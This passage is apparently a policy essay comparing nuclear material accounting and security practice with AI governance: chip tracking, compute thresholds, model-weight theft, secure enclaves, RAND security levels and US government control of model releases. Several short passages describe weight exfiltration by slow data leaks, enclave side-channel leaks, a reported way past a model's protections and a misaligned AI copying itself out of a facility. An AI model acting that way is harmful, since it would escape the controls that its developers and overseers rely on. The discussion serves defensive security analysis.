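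The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers timing the most promising approach, and its *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining timing with a central register. Timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not neighboring warehouses. A chip that is unplugged or offline doesn't respond at all.

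CSET would use electronic checks to generate leads and send inspectors to follow them up. It also wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers. Otherwise, companies that profit from selling chips would be responsible for reporting that their customers had lost some.

Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, is already running such a system. On 30 November 2026 it said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence tool to show where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department uses the tool's records in audits and that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about the number of chips in one large training cluster and a small fraction of what Nvidia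 sells.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress since May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go abroad. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several acceptable mechanisms, including on-site audits or inventories, certificates from an American company that its chips are "accounted for", and location checks like the one above. An exporter might therefore be able to comply without ever tracking a chip electronically.

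The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but its prospects were good. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0, according to the website Legis1. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed to go into the package. The final text had not appeared.

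The technology's readiness is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that they could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later decision to make its own tool compulsory supports the claim.

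The audits may be the weaker part of the bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version the committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which are little use unless they are random or come with very short notice. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the nuclear record supports the criticism. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another plant during an inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies as known ways to conceal a theft. A company with a month's warning could similarly borrow servers or fill its racks with empty cases. The March version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, rather than the original 180 days.

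### Which IAEA tools would transfer

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* is the most detailed comparison of the agency's methods with possible AI equivalents. Krawec (2026) judges 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme by how technically difficult each would be, whether it needs several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to do it, and how soon it could start. Krawec discusses three of the tools in full.

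The proposal rated highly feasible is a database modeled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System, which collects news, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts on nuclear activities and updates twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts then confirm or discard it. An AI version might collect model releases, patents, research papers and shipping records for chips. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any company or government.

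Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing new models and could add misuse incidents or summaries of the computation they used, but they would do so only for as long as it suited them.

The tool closest to material accounting is the physical inventory listing, which gets a low rating. A nuclear plant lists all its material by type, quantity, form and location, and the IAEA uses the list to calculate the material balance. A data centre could similarly report its chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment confidentially. Krawec considers the idea sound but unlikely to be adopted soon, because it needs an international body with the power to demand the reports.

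A single country might manage part of this sooner. The Chip Security Act would use American export law to require audits, inventories or location checks on chips in other countries, without an international body. It would cover only chips subject to American controls, and Beijing would have no reason to trust the results, but Krawec's low rating seems too pessimistic for a national scheme. The high rating for a database of public information also needs qualifying, because such a database is easy to build only in the sense that it relies on what people choose to publish. It could show that a data centre exists, but not how many chips are missing from it.

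### If 10,000 chips go missing

Counting chips is useful only if someone knows how many missing chips would matter. An Nvidia H100 running at about 40% of its theoretical speed during training does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take one such chip about 2.9 million days, or 2.9 million *chip-days*. With 10,000 diverted chips, it would take about 290 days.

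| Diverted chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

Ten thousand chips is a large but plausible number. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At the speed in this example, 8,000 chips would need about a year to do 10²⁶ operations if they were all connected in one place with good networking. Chips scattered among dozens of buyers couldn't train a large model nearly as fast.

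The IAEA makes a similar calculation, called *conversion time*. It estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent fuel. The IAEA uses these times to help set how quickly inspectors must detect a loss. By the same reasoning, an annual count of chips is too infrequent, because a group that took 10,000 chips the day after one count could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations more than two months before the next.

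Nobody needs to steal a chip to misuse it, however, since its owner could run a secret training job on chips that are all present and correct. To catch that, an inspector would have to balance the chips' working time:

unaccounted computing = chip-days available − declared use − idle time

This calculation has the same weakness as the one for the plutonium plant. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days in a year. A 1% error in its records is 365,000 chip-days, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold. For a company with a million chips, the same 1% would be enough to hide a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The laws in force don't require accounts of this kind, but Daley's scheme for declaring training runs would have the United States and China keep them, if the two could agree on how much detail to share.

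### The significant quantity keeps shrinking

The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and on the designer's skill, and the IAEA's figure can stay the same for decades. But AI developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

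If that continued for three years, the requirement would halve four and a half times, falling by a factor of about 23. A model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 4.4 × 10²⁴, well below even the European threshold. The 10,000 diverted chips could train that model in 13 days instead of 290, or about 440 chips could train it in 290 days. Ho and colleagues give a range of roughly 5 to 14 months for each halving, so the factor after three years could be anywhere from about 6 to 150. Even a factor of 6 would turn a loss that an inspector could reasonably have ignored into a serious one.

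Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives this kind of adaptation as one reason chips are not a "permanent chokepoint". The usual response is to revise the computation threshold. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could run a broad set of tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached an existing standard with less computation than before.

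As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and many of those models will be ordinary for their time. A regulator who wants to watch only the frontier would therefore raise the threshold, but one who worries about a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, would lower it, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes. A threshold meant to guard against a fixed danger may eventually fall so low that it covers many harmless models, and testing what a model can do then becomes the better guide.

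Training computation is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. Developers now get better answers from the same weights by letting a model reason for longer before it replies, and the training total doesn't include this later computation.

### A stolen copy leaves no gap

Suppose a company keeps one copy of a model's weights and a thief copies the file. A nuclear accountant would record an opening stock of one, no additions, no removals and a closing stock of one:

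1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

Counting chips and training computation would not reveal that a model's weights had been copied. Both counts would still balance, because no chips move and copying a file involves no training. Anyone who stole the weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would get the result of 2.9 million chip-days of work without any of it appearing in the accounts.

A thief would need very few chips to run a stolen model. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it, so two servers of eight chips might be enough to run it, though slowly for many users. A register that can detect 10,000 missing chips would probably not detect 16, and the thief could rent them instead.

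The flow of data out of the building can still be measured. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to leave on a connection of one gigabit per second. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that store the weights to one megabyte per second, the same transfer takes more than eleven days, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing a theft. Anthropic limits outgoing data for this reason. The nuclear equivalent is the radiation detector at a plant's gate rather than the material ledger.

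### The three levels, applied to counting

AI policy has hardly borrowed the vocabulary of nuclear material accounting. None of the three texts with training thresholds uses the specialist term "material accounting", and "inventories", which appears in the draft Chip Security Act, is an ordinary business term. Krawec's paper uses the IAEA's vocabulary because its purpose is to compare the two fields.

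AI policy documents have adopted the idea of material accounting for chips but not for computation, and nobody has found a way to account for model weights. A chip register, regular counts and location checks would together amount to material accounting, because the recorded number of chips could be compared with a physical count. The training-compute thresholds in European and American law trigger legal duties, and they came mainly from research on scaling.

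AI chips have no equivalent of the IAEA. The closest thing to international chip accounts is Nvidia's tool, which the company runs for one government's auditors. Those auditors depend on the seller of the chips, whereas IAEA inspectors don't have to rely on the firm that sold the uranium.

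## Secure enclaves: protected hardware and guarded facilities

A thief can copy model weights without anything going missing from an inventory, so a company that wants to protect its weights has to control where they are stored and what can read them. One way is to use a *secure enclave*, a term from computing rather than nuclear governance. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues date the early research on secure hardware to the 1980s. The phrase became familiar in 2013, when Apple named an isolated part of the iPhone 5S processor, which protects fingerprint data, the "Secure Enclave".

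AI policy also uses "enclave" for guarded sites that hold models or sensitive data. The British government is researching such protection, and its *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) covers both hardware and monitoring but doesn't use the phrase "secure enclave". The clearest use is in a nonprofit's draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which calls the most protected zones "Weight Enclaves". American security officials have long used "enclave" for a group of computers inside a single protected perimeter, so this sense probably comes from computing too.

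In the American programme called Secure Enclave, the name refers instead to protected manufacturing, and the chips made under it need not contain enclaves. The programme pays for a trusted supply of advanced chips for the US government under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking. Intel (2024) announced an award of up to $3 billion. The Defense Department handles the award, although the Commerce Department runs the wider subsidy scheme, according to Manufacturing Dive. In August 2025 the government turned $3.2 billion from the programme and $5.7 billion in unpaid grants into a 9.9% stake in Intel, which still has to deliver the chips.

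### How a sealed processor works

Suppose a government institute wants to test a company's model with secret questions about biology. The company doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the institute doesn't want to reveal its questions, partly because the company could train the model on them. Trask and colleagues, working with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, tried out a solution on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud:

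1. A researcher writes the test program, using made-up stand-ins for the model and the questions.
2. Both organisations read the program and sign it if they are satisfied with what it will reveal.
3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of each layer of software it has loaded, and signs the fingerprints with a secret key. This is *attestation*.
4. A verification service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones both sides expect.
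5. Each organisation sends its files in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts them, runs the program, releases only the agreed result and shuts down.

A fingerprint here is a short number calculated from the software, and changing a single character of the software changes the number completely. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without seeing the weights or the questions.

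The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of biology data. The process took 28 minutes on a joint call, but moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds. Most of the work was getting two organisations to agree on a program. OpenMined, the nonprofit that led the pilot, has since announced a test on a more realistic target in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

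Attestation can prove that the agreed program ran, but not that the program was a good test. The company might also supply a weaker model than the one it sells. To rule that out, the chip would also have to sign a fingerprint of the weights, and someone would have to compare it with that of the model customers use. The UK government includes model weights in its definition of attestation because it wants to confirm that a system is running exactly the weights someone approved.

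### The inspector's green light

Arms controllers have worked on a very similar problem. Before a country dismantles a warhead, an inspector may want to confirm that the container holds a real one, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal the design. An *information barrier* puts the detector and a simple computer inside a sealed box. The computer might check whether the object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002. Britain and Norway later built one together, but no treaty has put one into routine use.

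| | Processor enclave | Information barrier |
|---|---|---|
| What stays hidden | The weights and the test questions | The radiation measurements |
| What the outsider sees | Any result both sides agreed to release | A green or red light |
| What the owner has to trust | That the chip and the approved program leak nothing else | That the box leaks nothing else |
| What the outsider has to trust | The chip's maker, the verification service, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | That the owner has not rigged the box |

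Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a lot if the inspector may ask repeatedly. If an inspector knew that a warhead held between 2 and 6 kg of plutonium, and could change the threshold before each reading, ten readings would narrow the mass to a range of about 4 grams. The two sides therefore have to fix the threshold beforehand. AI developers face the same danger. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that a harmless-looking program that reads out one weight at a time could extract the whole model if run often enough.

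Hardware is harder to trust in AI verification than in warhead inspection. Two governments can build several identical information barriers, and the inspector can pick one at random to use and another to take home and dismantle. That works best with simple electronics. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype built around the 6502, a 1970s processor with a few thousand transistors. They chose it partly because nobody designing a chip in the 1970s would have thought to build in a way to deceive warhead inspectors. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so nobody can check one in this way. If the United States and China relied on attestation to enforce a limit on training, China would have to trust a secret key in a chip designed by an American company.

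Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves. Some attacks extract secrets from side effects of a computation, such as how long it takes, and others deliberately cause hardware errors. Trask and colleagues expect large clusters to add another risk, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model. Thiergart and colleagues warn that approved operations may each be safe alone but leak data when combined.

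The most serious weakness for arms control is that makers of commercial AI chips don't claim to protect against physical attacks. That is reasonable when a customer rents a chip from Microsoft and doesn't expect Microsoft to take it apart. Under a treaty, though, the inspected government has the chip in its own building and has the time, money and motive to open it.

### RAND's five security levels

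A processor enclave protects weights while a model runs, but a company also has to guard every other copy. RAND interviewed more than thirty experts and set out five levels of security for model weights, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the level before.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, yearly internal reviews |
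| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by two people for changes to sensitive code, tight limits on who can copy weights |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, enclaves that resist physical attack |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, armed guards, nobody working alone |

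The limits on outgoing data show why these levels are hard to specify. At SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected site in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights, so stealing a full copy would take 20 years. But a model stored at 16 bits per weight can still work fairly well at 4 bits, and RAND thinks a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. A thief could then need only a sixteenth of the data, which would take 15 months to steal. RAND therefore advises companies to calculate the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

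The experts broadly agreed about the lowest two security levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore better understood as informed guesses than tested standards. SL5 was still out of reach in 2024, and RAND expected that achieving it would probably take help from national security agencies.

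Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Weight Enclaves would be inside a larger network with no connection to the internet, and only tested and signed code could run in them, so researchers couldn't try out ideas directly on the weights. The rooms would have no windows, except where safety codes require them, and shielding would keep electronic signals from escaping. The draft also covers a kind of insider threat that weapons laboratories don't face with plutonium, in which a misaligned AI model tries to copy itself out of the building.

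A company can keep model weights in one place, but the ideas behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A later RAND report extends the five levels to these ideas. Guards can't stop an engineer who leaves for a rival from remembering a training method. US law can classify a bomb designer's knowledge as Restricted Data, but an AI company mostly has to rely on employment contracts and trade-secret law.

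### Two people at a time

The US armed forces don't allow anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

AI security has adopted versions of this rule for code and buildings. At SL3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. At SL5, nobody may work with the system without another trusted person present. The draft standard also requires two cleared people in the most sensitive areas at all times and two people to authorise operations on the weights.

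The two-person rule adds no protection if the second person approves a change without reading it, and a malicious change to software is easier to miss than someone opening a warhead casing. At SL4, RAND recommends that companies wait at least 24 hours before accepting changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people have time to notice a bad one.

### What companies promise about states

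In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) wrote that RAND's security levels had been "very influential" on company safety frameworks. Painter leads policy at METR, which advises companies on these frameworks. They typically start with ordinary commercial security and add protection against non-state hackers as models become more dangerous. Protection against states comes last, and Painter wrote that people disagree about whether it is possible and how long a company could withstand a state's attacks.

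The security standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups. The company's policy excluded state programmes that specifically targeted it, and its February 2026 policy doesn't guarantee protection against them either. Terms like "enclave" or "two-person control" in a company's plans therefore don't necessarily mean that it expects to keep out Chinese or Russian intelligence.

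Part of the reason is that security work takes people away from research. According to Painter, one person worried that a startup of 30 people might have to stop its research and put the whole team to work on security. A company that does this when its rivals don't falls behind them, and the same problem led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

### Weapons laboratories or ordinary computer security?

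Most of these measures come from the US government's general rules for protecting computers and secrets. Thiergart and colleagues based their draft on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute, and on construction rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle secret material. None of the draft's thirty references is about nuclear weapons. Even the two-person rule appears in the NIST catalogue, as "dual authorization, also known as two-person control".

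RAND borrows directly from the nuclear field in one place. At SL4, it wants staff with direct access to the weights to go through a programme like the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, and it cites that programme's manual for nuclear weapons. The military programme screens people before they work with the weapons, then keeps monitoring them for signs of unreliability, such as heavy drinking. A company can copy some of this, but it has no access to intelligence files on applicants, and state privacy laws may limit how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

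Rules for secret information are probably a better model for AI than rules for nuclear material, because a thief can steal weights, like documents, by copying them.

On the three-level test, AI policymakers did not take the term "secure enclave" from the nuclear field, and the concept seems to have developed separately. Chip designers wanted customers to be able to use computers they didn't own without exposing their data, while arms controllers wanted to inspect warheads without learning how to build them. Both groups arrived at a sealed device that releases an agreed answer. AI policymakers borrowed the concept of a guarded site mainly from intelligence agencies, but they took staff screening from the nuclear field.

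The institutions are much weaker than those that guard government secrets. An outside official has to accredit a room for top-secret intelligence before anyone can use it, but under the draft standard a company's own security chief would certify its enclave. The draft also lists as an open question whether such a certificate would provide any meaningful assurance.

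## State control: whether the words brought government ownership and licensing

AI companies decide for themselves how to guard their model weights, whereas after the Second World War Congress made the US government responsible for both owning and guarding plutonium.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 declared all "fissionable material" in the country, including any produced later, to be the property of a new Atomic Energy Commission. A private laboratory that made some in its own research would get compensation but couldn't keep the material. The commission also owned the plants that produced such material in quantity, though companies such as General Electric ran some of them under contract.

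The US Congress ended this arrangement in stages, letting private companies own nuclear reactors under a federal licence in 1954 and the fuel in 1964. Since then the American government has controlled civilian nuclear power mainly by licensing private owners. Europe has formally kept the older approach. Under the 1957 Euratom Treaty, enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use still belong to the European Atomic Energy Community, though the power companies that hold them have an almost unlimited right to use them.

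International nuclear rules put the duties on governments. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must keep national accounts of its nuclear material, so a plant reports to its own government, which reports to the IAEA. If a company hid plutonium, the IAEA would hold the state responsible.

The assumption in nuclear policy is that a government must be able to account for every kilogram of plutonium in its territory, whether it owns the material or licenses its owner. AI developed without that assumption. Hatz lists the contrast between private AI companies and early state control of nuclear technology among the differences that researchers consistently raise.

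### How to tell whether the words mattered

If officials who talk about nonproliferation start to license AI models, they may have got the idea from the word, but they might have done the same without it. Governments usually want a say in who has things that are dangerous in the wrong hands, including explosives, pathogens, plutonium and advanced AI. Security officials also tend to use the tools they know, so someone who has spent twenty years reviewing export licences will probably propose export licences for AI, whatever people call the technology.

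The most direct evidence that the vocabulary mattered would be a memo or early draft in which officials reasoned from the nuclear case to state control. A rule with a feature that makes sense for uranium but not for software would also be good evidence, because it would be hard to explain except as copying. Without either, one can compare policies to see whether governments take more control where they use more nuclear vocabulary. The chip export rules don't fit that pattern well, since their drafters preferred the word "diffusion" and restricted chips anyway.

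### The Gladstone report

The strongest evidence linking nuclear vocabulary to state control is *Defense in Depth*, a report that the small American company Gladstone AI published in early 2024. The State Department commissioned it in late 2022, reportedly through its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The report compares the effect of advanced AI on global security to the arrival of nuclear weapons. It recommends a new federal agency to license the training and release of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and would make training above a higher limit illegal. It also suggests that Congress urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, perhaps with prison sentences for offenders.

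The report uses the nuclear frame and calls for state control, and its client was a nonproliferation bureau, where officials already think in nuclear terms. This shows at most that the frame and proposals for state control can come from the same office. It doesn't show that the frame produced the recommendations, because a nonproliferation bureau is likely to commission work on proliferation and to attract contractors who already see the problem that way. The report also carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views, and Congress hasn't created the agency it proposed.

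A second example, by contrast, used a nuclear name for a proposal that would leave ownership unchanged. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The government owned what the original Manhattan Project produced, but the commission recommended long-term federal contracts and funding for private AI and cloud companies.

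### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government took far more control in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of the more powerful Mythos 5, which it had made available to only a few users because of its hacking ability. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter ordered Anthropic to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours.

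The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it probably relied on export regulations that cover "technology" as well as goods. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as an export to that person's home country. Officials can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. They had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

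How well this law fits an AI model depends on what the government meant to control. Weights are the easiest case, because they are a file of technical information. But Claude's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees with access to them. The government might instead treat dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. That would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers. The broadest reading, that using a model remotely is itself an export, is legally doubtful because export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access.

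The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way past Fable's protections that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The company and the administration were already fighting in court over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so personal hostility may also have played a part.

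Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), by which time the models had been unavailable for eighteen days.

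This was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. It was a serious exercise of state power, but it had little in common with the law of 1946. The government took no weights and no shares, and Anthropic remained the owner throughout. (Its stake in Intel came from chip subsidies.)

The language of the dispute wasn't especially nuclear either. In public, officials talked about cyberweapons, foreign nationals and trust. The "is informed" letter is linked to nonproliferation, since rules from the early 1990s let officials use such letters to stop exports to foreign nuclear, missile and chemical weapons programmes. But that link comes from law and official habit, and export officials would have had this fast tool even if nobody had compared AI to uranium.

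The episode also showed that AI is far from the monopoly that early nuclear law assumed. Lawfare reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised that anyone could run it anywhere. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted another as free of "the risk of export controls". These developers can't have built their models in a day, so the letter probably influenced their marketing more than their research. But a foreign customer who lost Fable could look for another model, while a reactor owner in 1946 could not have looked for another source of plutonium.

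### Licensing without a licence

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes government reviews of up to 30 days that focus on hacking and other national-security concerns. The order says it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing or new statute.

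Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it to only a few partners. It said the government had requested this limit and that it had told officials who the partners were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together did what the title describes. He says that no single step amounts to a licence, but that officials now decide when a company may release a model and who may see it first. A company may describe its cooperation as voluntary, but it knows what happened to Anthropic. The Center opposes the administration on most things, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had already reached a similar view. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026)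 called the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

The evidence for this is good, but it comes from two companies in one summer. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it feared an export order and partly because it wanted good relations with a large customer. Anthropic's case is clearer because it had no choice.

Calling the system "licensing" also makes it sound more orderly than it is. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under published rules. The commission must explain its decision and may have to defend it in court. The AI framework has no public rules. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but kept it confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the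 president in September to release it. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a company may share a model with a foreign government. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies.

Officials may have more discretion under such a system than a licensing law would give them. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace it with a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, along with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Congress was also considering milder rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill dated the same day as Trump's order, covers transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

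The administration thus took control of releases while officially rejecting licensing. If its vocabulary had determined its policy, it would have left Fable alone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, offers another explanation, *securitisation*, in which a question moves from ordinary politics into national security. Political scientists who developed this idea in the 1990s argued that language largely brings about the move, because once leaders describe something as a threat to the nation's survival, they can justify measures that people would otherwise resist. On this account, the words that mattered in June 2026 were "national security" and "cyberweapon", which officials could have used even if nobody had compared the technology to the bomb.

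### Auditors and board committees

In September the same administration endorsed a very different arrangement. On the 29th, Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should:

1. set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
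2. have an internal team check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports

The accord leaves control with the companies. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories as saying, "We believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes a vague reference to possible future laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

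This vocabulary comes from company accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy trader Enron collapsed amid an accounting fraud. The act requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and an independent board committee to oversee the outside auditor. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The accord applies nearly the same structure to AI models.

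But those financial rules have force because Sarbanes-Oxley created a public board that inspects auditors, and because an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no such board and no penalties. Auditing AI is also harder, because accountants have agreed rules for what counts as revenue, while AI evaluators are still working out how to tell whether a model is safe. Financial terms, like nuclear ones, thus entered AI policy without the institutions behind them.

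The government has since become a little more involved. Its AI task force met the six signatories on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for standards on controls and for board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. Clayton is also a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rules on company accounts, so professional habit could explain the choice of auditors at least as well as it explains the choice of export controls.

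### Aircraft certificates and product safety

In June, shortly before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei had proposed much stronger public control in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He would model regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Models above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a release only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and there would be protection against political favouritism.

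This counts against the idea that state control requires nuclear vocabulary, but not against state control itself. An American manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until the FAA certifies the design, and the agency can ground it afterwards, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Amodei's plan would give the government a similar veto, and he reached it by comparing AI to aircraft.

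The aviation comparison has its own weakness. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, investigators found that this delegation had left the agency knowing too little about a flawed control system. AI regulators would probably depend on developers even more, since few people outside the companies understand the newest models. Amodei would let private evaluators do the testing, provided the government authorises and inspects them.

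His essay also uses nuclear comparisons, but for other purposes. He says AI could reshape geopolitics as nuclear weapons did, and calls for a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. He also warns that the most powerful systems may one day look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments may then need stricter rules than he proposes now. He seems to judge how severe each danger is first, and then choose a comparison to fit.

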